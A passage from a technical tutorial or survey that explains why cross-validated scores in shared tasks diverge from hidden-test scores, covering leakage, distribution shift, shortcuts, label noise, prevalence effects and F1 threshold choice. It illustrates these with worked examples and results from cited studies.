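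These studies measured benchmark scores, not the gap between CV and hidden-test scores, so applying them here is an inference. Synthetic data can also leak information indirectly. *SynBench* (2025) found that classifiers trained on synthetic text did better when the model that wrote the text had seen the original dataset in pretraining. A team can therefore bring information about held-out posts into training by using a generator that saw them in pretraining, even if the team never showed them to it.

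Not every public dataset is contaminated. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of mistakes in security research with language models, found no trace of PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerable code, in Common Crawl, a large web archive used for pretraining. Outsiders often can't tell whether a dataset is contaminated, because most developers don't disclose their training data, so *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends that a trusted organisation keep some of the evaluation material hidden, as the organisers of a shared task do.

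### Leaks that the test set shares

Leakage between folds causes a gap between the CV score and the test score only if the test set does not have the same leak. *Chasing Shadows* trained a model to find vulnerable code on three datasets and added between 20% and 100% of the test items to the training data. The F1 on the test set rose almost in proportion to the share added. If organisers overlook duplicates between the released data and the test set, the official score rises in the same way. Duplicates within the released data also raise the CV score. If both kinds of duplicate are about equally common, the two scores agree, but both are too high.

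Some mistakes that invalidate a scientific paper create no gap between cross-validated and test scores in a competition. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. If the test set has the same column, a competition system will do equally well in cross-validation and on the test, and its failure will show only with patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

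In many tasks the test set also overlaps partly with the training data. Suppose that 30% of the test posts in the earlier example come from authors who also appear in the training data. The official accuracy would then be 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.786. The estimate from random folds would be 8.4 points too high, and the estimate from grouped folds would be 3.6 points too low because it is based only on new authors.

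## What happens when the test data come from somewhere else?

Keeping each author's posts in one fold helps a team estimate how its system will perform on new authors, but not on posts from another platform or a later year, or on labels from different annotators. The middle bracket of the decomposition, S_P(f) − S_Q(f), captures the effect of such changes. It is the system's score on the distribution of the released data, P, minus the same system's score on the distribution of the test data, Q. Its size depends on what has changed and on what the system has learned to rely on.

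### Three kinds of shift

A labelled item is a pair of a text x and its label y. We can write the distribution of such pairs in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The test texts are of a different kind, but any given text would still get the same label. Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. The test set may have fewer harmful posts, for example, but they look like those in the training data. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) describes these two as the kinds of shift that are easy to characterise.

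Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes because the label has come to mean something else, so the same text would now get a different label. (Label shift also alters p(y | x), since an ambiguous post is less likely to be harmful when harmful posts are rare. But reweighting the classes undoes that change, and it can't undo a change of definition.)

SemEval-2026 Task 13 was built around covariate shift. Its first subtask was to decide whether a person or a language model had written a piece of code. According to Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, the training data were 91% Python, with some C++ and Java, and consisted entirely of solutions to algorithmic problems. Only 28% of the test data were such Python solutions. The rest included JavaScript, C#, PHP and Go, code from research and production software, and many snippets that mixed code with ordinary text. Their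 system had a macro-F1 of 0.993 on the validation data, which resembled the training data, and 0.845 on the test data.

Other systems lost far more. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned three language models for the same subtask.

| Model size (parameters) | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| 32 billion | 0.994 | 0.760 |
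| 72 billion | 0.996 | 0.789 |

Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's validation score by 47 points, from 0.523, but raised its test score by little more than one point, from 0.436. Berdichevsky and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate or a second pass through the data improved the validation score and lowered the test score, so a team tuning on validation data alone would have chosen settings that did worse on the test. In a related benchmark, *AICD Bench* (2026), a new type of software lowered detectors' performance more than a new programming language did.

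The share of machine-written code may have changed too, but the evidence for this label shift is weak. Without fine-tuning, the largest of the three models labelled almost everything human-written, yet it scored higher on the test set (0.449) than on validation (0.359). Berdichevsky and colleagues infer that machine-written code was less common in the test set. If the model's error rates had stayed the same, about 70% of the test items would have to be human-written, compared with 48% in training. However, the precision and recall that Chauhan and Nur report for each class on the test set imply a nearly even split.

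The change in p(y), the distribution of labels, is clearer in the CXR-LT 2026 challenge, on recognising findings in chest X-rays. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* that the organisers kept test images from the main source only if they showed at least one of the findings. The training set also contained images with none of them, so choosing the test images by label changed p(y) directly.

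The challenge also involved a possible concept shift. The 142,928 training images were labelled automatically from radiologists' written reports, and any finding without a matching label counted as absent. For the test images, radiologists had reviewed the findings by hand. An image with an overlooked finding could therefore be labelled negative by the automatic procedure but positive by the manual one. In text tasks, most changes of annotators or guidelines affect borderline items in the same way.

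### Why no random split can reveal a shift

Two competitions could release the same 1,000 posts but draw their hidden test sets from different sources. The first takes its test set from the same pool as the released posts, while the second collects posts from another platform and hires new annotators. A team's CV score would be the same in both because it depends only on the released posts, but its official scores could be far apart. More folds, repeated shuffling or nested CV would not help, since none of these adds information about the test distribution Q.

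Random splitting also hides differences within the released data. If half the posts come from one forum and half from another, every fold is split about evenly between them, and every model trains on both. Stratifying the folds removes chance differences in their class proportions too.

A team can restore some of this variety by splitting the data by a known attribute, such as forum or month. If the organisers release the test texts without labels, the team can also compare their vocabulary, length or topics with the training data. This can expose a covariate shift but not a concept shift, because a new annotation rule leaves the texts unchanged.

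### Shortcuts

A change of source hurts a model's performance most when the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the released data because of how those data were collected. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular corpus of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. The real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only the "subject" field had an F1 of 1.000, because the two classes shared no subject names. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

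Verma tried to clean such data by deleting the subject field, the agency's name and 6,251 duplicate documents, but the F1 of a simple word-count classifier only fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left it at 0.926. Verma argues that editorial style as a whole reveals the source, and that style is spread over far too many words for anyone to remove.

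To test how well this signal transfers, Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others. F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, but the new test set also had different class proportions. When Verma restored the original proportions by removing real articles at random, F1 rose to 0.9427. So about 13.6 of the 18.4 lost points came from label shift and a decision threshold that no longer suited the data, and the other 4.8 came from the classifier being worse at telling the classes apart.

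The problem was worse with a more powerful model. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9993 on a random split. On the new subjects it scored only 0.689, even with the original class shares and after a validation F1 of 0.9995. The simpler classifier lost almost nothing when tested on a different time period, presumably because the same outlets had written those articles. A hidden test set of later articles would therefore not have exposed the shortcut either.

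Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements with verdicts by fact-checkers. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.50 is chance. LIAR is a hard test for these classifiers because short statements are very different from news articles and often can't be judged without outside facts. Even so, the result leaves little reason to think that the near-perfect scores measured how well the classifiers detect falsehood.

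### Eighteen datasets of malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how a change of data source affects classifiers that label language model inputs as malicious or benign. The study combined 18 public datasets, for a total of about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a logistic regression that predicted each item's label from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally when it processes the item. Fomin evaluated the classifier in three ways.

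- Five-fold cross-validation on the combined data gave an AUC of 0.996.
- Official held-out test sets, which six of the datasets provide, gave 0.997.
- Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) gave 0.912.

In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, each fold is an entire dataset. The classifier trains on all the others and then labels items from a source it has never seen. Fomin merged one very small dataset with a similar one, which left 17 rounds. Across pairs of one malicious and one benign item, the classifier ranked the benign item higher 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO.

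The first result used an eight-billion-parameter model from the Llama family. With three other language models, the CV scores were 0.998 or 0.999 and the LODO scores ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between the two scores across the four models. All four CV scores were nearly perfect, so they could not be used to predict which model's score would drop most under LODO.

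The loss also varied greatly between datasets. For the six that have official test sets, the accuracies with the Llama model were as follows.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Test items from a known source | Whole dataset left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
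| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different items from each dataset, and the test set for deepset has only 116, so small differences mean little.

Fomin computed the overall LODO AUC from the pooled predictions of 17 classifiers, each of which may score items on a slightly different scale. A malicious item from one dataset can then rank below a benign item from another, even if both classifiers order their own items well. This may explain part of the 8.4-point gap, but the accuracies in the table also fell, and they don't mix scores across classifiers.

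Shortcuts may explain the gap, since the activations contain the information a shortcut would need. A second classifier identified which dataset an item came from with 89.1% accuracy on the raw activations, which the main classifier used, and 96.6% on a sparse re-encoding of them. Always naming the largest dataset would be right only about 14% of the time.

Fomin also compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when the classifier was trained without one dataset. Of the 50 most important features in the sparse encoding, 14 lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. (The count ranges from 7 to 28 with stricter or looser cut-offs.) Deleting all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could take over, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples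 of a certain kind of input. The classifier may then fail because it lacks relevant training data, even if it used no shortcuts.

Standard remedies did not close the gap. Fomin tried seven, including adversarial training and several ways of reweighting items so that no dataset or class dominates. Adversarial training penalises the system when another network can tell which dataset an item came from. The seven remedies changed average LODO accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the signals that identify the dataset seem to overlap with those that identify malicious items, and removing the former also damages the latter. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better version of one of them might do more.

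### Does the result depend on single-class datasets?

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious examples and five contain only benign ones. A classifier can label examples from these 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Critics could fairly object that this benchmark encourages such shortcuts, and that the problem would be much smaller in a shared task where every source supplies both classes.

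Fomin responds by analyzing the mixed-class datasets separately. Across all six, the average gap between CV and LODO accuracy was 41.1 points. One of the six is almost a single-class dataset, since 95% of it is malicious. Without it, the average gap was 12.5 points, and the gaps ranged from 3.4 to 22.2.

Fomin does not say whether the classifiers in this analysis still trained on the single-class datasets, which matters because they could have learned shortcuts there. They probably did not. In the main experiment, the lowest accuracy on any mixed dataset was 63.1%, so no average gap could have exceeded 36.9 points. The gap of 41.1 points must therefore come from different classifiers, most likely ones trained only on mixed datasets.

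If so, the reply is sound, and a large gap can occur without single-class sources. A source with both classes can still offer shortcuts, for example if its makers wrote the malicious items themselves and copied the benign ones from a website. But we can't tell from this analysis how much the single-class datasets add to the gap, because the 12.5 points are a difference in accuracy and the original 8.4 a difference in AUC, and because a classifier trained on only a few datasets has less varied material to learn from.

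The official test sets in this study were as separate from the training items as those of any shared task, yet the score on them was still 0.997. Withholding labels protects a test score against selection optimism, but it protects against shortcuts only if the test items come from other sources. Otherwise the shortcut works on the test items too, and the CV and official scores can agree although both are far too high for any other use, as can happen with a leak that the test set shares. A team that removes the shortcut may even drop in the ranking. A large gap between CV and official scores may simply mean that the organisers looked for new sources, as the AraGenre 2026 organisers did with their 74 unseen genres.

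### Several shifts at once

A new source usually changes the texts, the class shares and the labelling rules together. In *Exploration and Evaluation of Bias in Cyberbullying Detection with Machine Learning*, Root, Jakubowski and Vanamala (2024) trained classifiers on each of three Twitter datasets and tested them on the other two. They tuned two kinds of decision-tree classifier by six-fold cross-validation and took the ten best settings of each. Macro-F1 fell in all six train-test pairs, by between 0.17 and 0.39, with an average drop of 0.222.

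The three datasets differ greatly in how they define the positive class and in how many of their tweets belong to it. The first counts any of several forms of cyberbullying as positive, and 83% of its tweets are positive. The second reserves the positive label for hate speech and treats merely offensive tweets as negative, which leaves about 5% positive. The third contains tweets found by searching for terms related to white nationalism, about 15% of which are labelled as harassment. Moving from the first dataset to the second produced the largest drop in performance, as one would expect from their different definitions and class shares.

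Root and colleagues describe each set of annotators as a function from tweets to labels. A classifier that has learned one function well will still make errors on data labelled with another. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the test tweets contained too many unfamiliar words, and found that scores did not drop more for pairs with more unfamiliar words. But they did not relabel any tweets under a common definition, and they acknowledge that they have not shown labelling caused the drop. Their baseline was also the best cross-validation score from a large search, so selection probably inflated it a little.

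A new source can also produce higher scores. In the second task of CXR-LT 2026, systems had to recognise six findings for which they had received no training labels. The organisers scored them on 305 images from the same Spanish collection as the training data and on 79 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The ranking metric was mean average precision, which summarises precision for each finding over all thresholds. All three teams scored higher on the NIH images.

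| Team | Average precision, internal | Average precision, external | AUC, internal | AUC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| G | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

The AUC columns suggest that class shares explain part of the improvement, because AUC does not depend on class shares and it rose for only one of the three teams. Average precision tends to be low for rare findings, and in the internal set scoliosis accounted for 80% of the images while the other findings were rare. The external set was more even, with bulla, an air pocket in the lung, making up 27% of the images, up from 5% in the internal set.

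Dong and colleagues also suggest that the external images may have been clearer, because the organisers searched reports for likely cases and kept only those that radiologists confirmed. The annotation record does not fit this very well, because the two radiologists who independently read every candidate disagreed on 49 of the 79 images that entered the test set, and a third had to decide. The uncertainty is large in any case with so few images, and Dong and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

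### Rebuilt test sets

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), following the original collection procedures to change as little as possible besides the images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop.

The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line described the relation well:

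new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model at 70% on the old test set would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model at 80% about 68.6%. The latest models lost slightly less than the early ones, which is evidence against overfitting to the old test set. If a decade of tuning on the same images had caused overfitting, the latest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They could restore the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

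Later work explained why the new images were harder even though the researchers had tried to prevent it. The researchers had shown each image to about ten annotators, recorded the share who accepted its label, and matched the new images to the old ones on that share. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that noise in the recorded shares biases the match. They compare this to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will show ten heads and be wrongly matched. Similarly, a new image could match an old one on the recorded share even though annotators in general would accept its label less often.

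The same happened with the images. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered out confusing images, whereas the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool, so a new image with a high reading was more likely to have got it by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 annotators per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Organisers who match a new test set to an old one by a noisy measure of difficulty can make the new set harder in the same way without noticing.

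In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark in which systems answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They kept the original instructions for writing questions and answers but took passages from four sources. They then scored more than 100 existing systems by F1, which here measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the reference answer. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves as a human baseline.

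| Source of passages | Average drop, systems | Average drop, the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, as in the original | about 1.5 | – |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row shows that neither years of competition on the old test set nor the new round of annotation had much effect on scores. The procedure was the same for all four sources, so the larger drops must come mostly from the texts, and the comparison is one of the cleaner measurements of covariate shift. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, their scores fell very little, so the questions were still answerable. Miller and colleagues tried to predict the drops from answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required, but none of these explained much.

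Rankings largely held here as well. Scores on the original test set explained about 90% of the variation in scores on Reddit and Amazon. But there were exceptions near the top, where rank matters most to a competitor. The leading system lost almost ten points on the *New York Times* passages and fell to fifth place on the Amazon ones. Training on more datasets helped some systems. Miller and colleagues also tested entries from a 2019 shared task, whose teams trained on six datasets and were tested on 12 unseen ones. On Reddit and Amazon, the best of these entries beat every system trained only on SQuAD, but many of the others were no more robust than usual.

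*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how researchers use this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", to predict performance on shifted data. The prediction requires the slope and intercept of the line, which a team cannot estimate before it sees test scores. The team can only hope that the system with the best CV score will also do best on the test.

That hope has limits, because the systems in these studies ranged from early baselines to the state of the art, and such a wide range helps to produce a strong correlation, as it did for the pooled GermEval scores. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested the effect of changing the relation between source and label. It compared five runs that differed only in their random seed, using accuracy on the group of items each model handled worst. Accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy after the shift, but the size of the shift was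 a strong predictor. With only five runs, all so similar, the correlation would be weak even if the two accuracies were closely related across more varied systems. But a team choosing between variants of one system is also comparing similar models, so it faces much the same problem.

### When the hidden labels are the problem

Errors in the test labels can also give a good system a low official score. In the earlier example of 100 harmful and 900 harmless posts, suppose the annotators mislabel 5% of each class at random. They will label 95 of the harmful posts and 45 of the harmless ones as harmful. Even a perfect classifier, which flags exactly the 100 truly harmful posts, will then have a measured precision of 95% and a recall of 95 out of 140, or 68%, so its F1 will be 0.79.

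Label errors lower the CV and test scores equally when they are as common in the released data as in the test data, so a gap appears only when the error rates differ. Suppose a two-class system predicts the true class for 95% of items, and 10% of the labels in the released data are wrong at random but the test labels are all correct. Its expected CV accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and its expected test accuracy is 0.95. The CV score is nine points too low because the wrong labels make many correct predictions count as errors.

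Random errors in the test labels lower all scores and shrink the differences between systems, but on average they don't change the ranking by accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Consistent differences between annotators are worse because they can change the ranking. If the training annotators counted insults against politicians as harmful and the test annotators did not, a system that learned the original rule perfectly will raise false alarms on the test. A cruder system that overlooks such insults may beat it because its errors happen to match the new rule.

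Automatic labelling can make the CV score misleadingly high. In the largest of the three cyberbullying datasets, Root and colleagues estimate that about 25,000 of the 48,000 tweets came from a program that searched for words typical of each class and labelled every tweet it found accordingly. A classifier can learn to recognise those search words, which will raise its CV score. It would raise the official score too if the task's organisers used the same program for the hidden test set.

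Even careful human annotators don't match the reference answers perfectly. Miller and colleagues each practised on 500 examples with known answers, then scored 95.1 on the original SQuAD data and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions. They probably lost some points because people choose slightly different words for the same answer. The best system scored 95.1 and 92.3 on the same two sets. At that level, a further gain may only mean that a system has become better at imitating the annotators' habits.

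## Why do precision and recall swing, and why do false positives multiply?

A new data source often contains a different share of positive items. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on that share, because each is calculated within one class. Precision is calculated from items of both classes, so it can drop sharply even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

### How precision depends on prevalence

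Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. A share π of all items is positive, and the classifier flags a share R of those, which gives πR correct flags per item. The other 1 − π are negative, and it flags a share F of those, which gives (1 − π)F false alarms. Precision is the correct share of all flags:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For a classifier with R = 0.80 and F = 0.05, this gives the following.

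| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | False-positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 3.25 |

False-positive bias is the number of items the classifier flags divided by the number that are actually positive. At 2% prevalence, this classifier flags 3.25 items for every positive item. The bias also equals recall divided by precision, so readers can calculate it when a paper reports both. A value of 1 means the classifier flags as many items as there are positives, but some of the flagged items may still be negative.

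If the released data had 10% positives and the test set 2%, F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.38 and macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.67. Label shift alone would cause these drops, even with no mistake in the cross-validation. It also lowers other summary scores, such as Matthews correlation, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a tumour classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. When the share of malignant cases drops from half to a tenth, the classifier's Matthews correlation drops from 0.70 to 0.56.

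The same formula is easier to reason with in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

With a recall R of 0.80 and a false-positive rate F of 5%, R/F is 16. At 10% prevalence, the odds that a random item is positive are 1 to 9, so the odds that a flag is correct are 16 to 9. At 2% prevalence, the odds that a flag is correct fall to 16 to 49. False positives also do more damage to precision than missed positives. Raising recall from 0.80 to its maximum of 1 improves the odds by only a quarter. Doubling the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% halves the odds, although the classifier has changed its decision on only one negative item in 20.

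Prevalence can vary even between folds of one dataset. In the facial action unit data, the share of frames with lips pressed together ranged from 2.6% to 5.5% depending on which people were in the fold. This accounts for some of the variation in F1 between folds.

### Why systems flag too many items

Teams often make their classifiers flag rare classes more readily, usually by changing the training data or the loss function. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes how adding examples of one class raises the model's probabilities for that class and the number of items it assigns to it.

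In the GermEval defamation subtask, Steigerwald and colleagues added synthetic tweets that doubled the share of defamatory tweets in the training folds from 12.7% to 25.4%, which multiplied the odds that a training tweet is defamatory by 2.34. If the synthetic tweets resemble the real ones and the model fits the data well, the odds it assigns to each tweet increase by the same factor. An output of 0.50 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.30.

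Class weights work the same way. If errors on positive items count w times as much in training, a well-fitted model's odds are w times too high. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, trained a system to detect depression from Reddit posts as early as possible. The training data had 102 depressed users and 807 others, so Chiu set the weight to 807/102, or 7.9. With that weight, a user whose true probability of depression is 11% gets an output of 0.50. On 179 validation users, one version of the system flagged 37, of whom 20 were depressed, so its false-positive bias was 1.85. The weight was probably not the only cause of the false positives, because the system flagged anyone whose score stayed above the threshold for three consecutive rounds of posts, and many users had hundreds of rounds.

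Neither method by itself creates a gap between the cross-validation and test scores. As long as the held-out folds keep the original class shares, as they did in the GermEval system, the cross-validation score already accounts for the extra false positives. For example, Bestgen used cross-validation to tune the weight of the positive class in a system for detecting condescending language. On the test set, the system had a precision of 0.348 and a recall of 0.552, so it flagged about 1.6 times as many paragraphs as were condescending, yet its cross-validation score was only 0.03 too high.

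Most of that 0.03 gap may be due to prevalence. Bestgen reports that flagging every paragraph gave an F1 of 0.153 on the test set. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, π, so F1 is 2π/(1 + π). The test set's prevalence was therefore 8.3%, compared with 9.5% in the released data. At a prevalence of 9.5%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the system's F1 would have been 0.452 instead of 0.427, a difference of 0.025.

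### The best threshold for F1

Even a team that doesn't alter its training data may end up with a low decision threshold, because a low threshold can raise F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, when predicted probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items with a predicted probability of 0.3 are positive.

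A short argument shows why. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (flagged items + truly positive items)

Suppose we flag one more item, with probability s of being positive. On average, the numerator grows by 2s and the denominator grows by 1. The fraction rises only if 2s is greater than its current value, F1, so flagging the item helps as long as s is above F1/2.

The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the best achievable F1 is 0.70, the threshold should be 0.35. It should be very low for a class that the system can barely recognise, and a classifier with uninformative scores maximises F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to medical articles. After they set the thresholds to maximise macro-F1, the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus",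 to more than a third of the test articles. The F1 for "Platypus" was at most 0.0005, but this would be hard to notice in an average over thousands of terms.

The rule also shows that a threshold of 0.50 is usually too low when class weights are fully balanced. With such weights, an output of 0.50 corresponds to a true probability equal to the prevalence, which was 0.11 in Chiu's data. Chiu's system had an F1 of about 0.70, so the best threshold for calibrated probabilities would have been about 0.35. A team can still train with class weights, but it should choose the threshold afterwards rather than assume that 0.50 is suitable.

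Most teams choose the threshold by trying many values on held-out data, so the result depends partly on luck. Suppose a classifier's scores carry no information and 20 of 1,000 items are positive. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.04. But if the item with the highest score happens to be positive, flagging that item alone gives 2/21, or 0.10, and the search will choose a threshold that is far too strict. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse. They calculate that this accident remains possible until the tuning set has about (1 − π)/π² items, which is 2,450 at a prevalence π of 2%. In their simulations with very rare labels, the chosen thresholds flagged almost nothing, although flagging everything was the best strategy.

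So tuning can err in both directions. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system for recognising tweets that reclaim slurs against LGBTQ+ people. The system combined extra positive examples, made by translating tweets into another language and back, with class weights and a threshold tuned for F1. In Spanish, it had a precision of 0.368 and a recall of 0.875, so it flagged 2.4 tweets for every reclaimed one. The ratio was 1.1 in English and 0.9 in Italian, so the same method led to heavy over-flagging in only one of three languages. The paper reports no validation scores, so it is unclear whether the Spanish problem was visible before the test.

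### Equal in cross-validation, unequal on the test

F1 often changes little over a wide range of thresholds. Bestgen submitted two versions with quite different parameters, one chosen for the best cross-validation score and one for a balance of precision and recall, and their test scores differed by less than 0.005. When prevalence changes, the choice between versions with nearly equal scores can matter a great deal.

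Suppose the classifier's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with equal spread, and one threshold gives a recall of 0.80 at a false-positive rate of 0.05. Its AUC is then 0.96. The thresholds below are probabilities calibrated for data with 10% positives.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 10% | F1 at 2% | Bias at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.80 | 5.0% | 0.71 | 0.38 | 3.25 |
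| 0.36 | 0.72 | 2.9% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 2.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.4% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

A team with 10% positives in its released data would see the same cross-validated F1, 0.71, at thresholds of 0.23 and 0.55. On a test set with 2% positives, F1 would fall to 0.38 at the lower threshold and 0.53 at the higher one. The best cross-validated F1 is 0.73, at a threshold of 0.36, which is half the F1, as the rule requires. That threshold would score 0.46 on the test set.

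The last row shows the oracle threshold for the 2% test set, which is the one a team would choose if it knew the test labels. It raises F1 only from 0.46 to 0.55, recovering a third of the 0.27 lost between CV and the test. No threshold can recover the rest, because rare positives are harder to find among more negatives.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

If a team knows the test prevalence, it can correct its probabilities without retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the correction from Bayes' theorem: multiply the probability of each class by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. For two classes, with old prevalence π and new prevalence π′, this becomes

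p′ = p·(π′/π) / [ p·(π′/π) + (1 − p)·(1 − π′)/(1 − π) ]

For example, a model trained on data with 10% positives might assign a post a 0.60 probability of being harmful. The test set has 2% positives.

1. For the positive class, 0.60 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.120.
2. For the negative class, 0.40 × 0.98/0.90 = 0.436.
3. The corrected probability is 0.120 / (0.120 + 0.436) = 0.22.

The system would have flagged this post at the CV threshold of 0.36. In the example above, the best F1 at 2% prevalence is 0.55, so the new threshold on the corrected scale is half of that, about 0.28, and the post falls below it. Correcting the probabilities but keeping the threshold at 0.36 would also be wrong, because that is too strict on the corrected scale.

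The same formula undoes the effect of class weights or added examples, where π is the artificial class share and π′ is the real one. It assumes that the probabilities were calibrated before the correction and that only the class shares have changed. If harmful posts look different on the new platform, the formula will not account for that difference, and the corrected probabilities will be unreliable.

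Organisers rarely announce the test prevalence. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives a procedure for estimating it from unlabelled test items. The procedure starts with the training prevalence, corrects the classifier's probabilities to match the current estimate, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The result can be badly wrong if the test texts also differ from the training texts, because the procedure treats any general rise or fall in the scores as a change in prevalence.

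### When recall collapses instead

A system can also flag too few posts. Many classifiers in effect add up evidence for the positive class, such as insults, slogans or typical phrases. They detect fewer of these signs in unfamiliar texts, so scores fall for harmful and harmless posts alike. Only the most blatant cases still cross the threshold, and those tend to be true positives.

If every score in the normal-distribution example with 10% positives and a threshold of 0.23 falls by one standard deviation, recall drops from 0.80 to 0.44, precision rises from 0.64 to 0.92, and F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.59. AUC stays the same because the order of the posts hasn't changed.

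Chiu's depression system showed this kind of swing, though with a single validation split rather than cross-validation. With a fixed threshold, precision was 0.541 and recall 1.000 on the validation users, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 on the official test. Precision rose and recall fell in all five of Chiu's runs. F1 hardly changed, from 0.702 to 0.72, so a team that looked only at F1 would have missed the swing.

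A larger share of depressed users in the test data could explain the rise in precision, but not the fall in recall. Chance is also unlikely to explain the fall, because a system with a true recall of 0.71 would find all 20 depressed validation users only about once in 1,000 times. Both changes would make sense if the system gave the new users lower scores. If the share of depressed users stayed at 11%, the false-positive rate must have fallen from 10.7% to about 3.5%. Selection may have contributed in some runs, because Chiu used the validation users to decide when to stop training the rule that raises alerts. The metric for that decision penalises a missed user about eight times as heavily as a false alarm, so it favours high recall on those users.

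A classifier can have high precision and low recall because its criteria are too strict, even if the data have not changed. In the COLIEE 2026 task of finding the paragraphs that support a legal conclusion, one team used language models to check each candidate. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) reports a precision of 0.76 for one of the team's runs, the highest of any team. The team's best run had an F1 of 0.443 and a precision above 0.70, which implies a recall of at most 0.32. The paper attributes this pattern to the models' overly strict criteria, and such a system would presumably have low recall in cross-validation too.

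### When a threshold meets different scores

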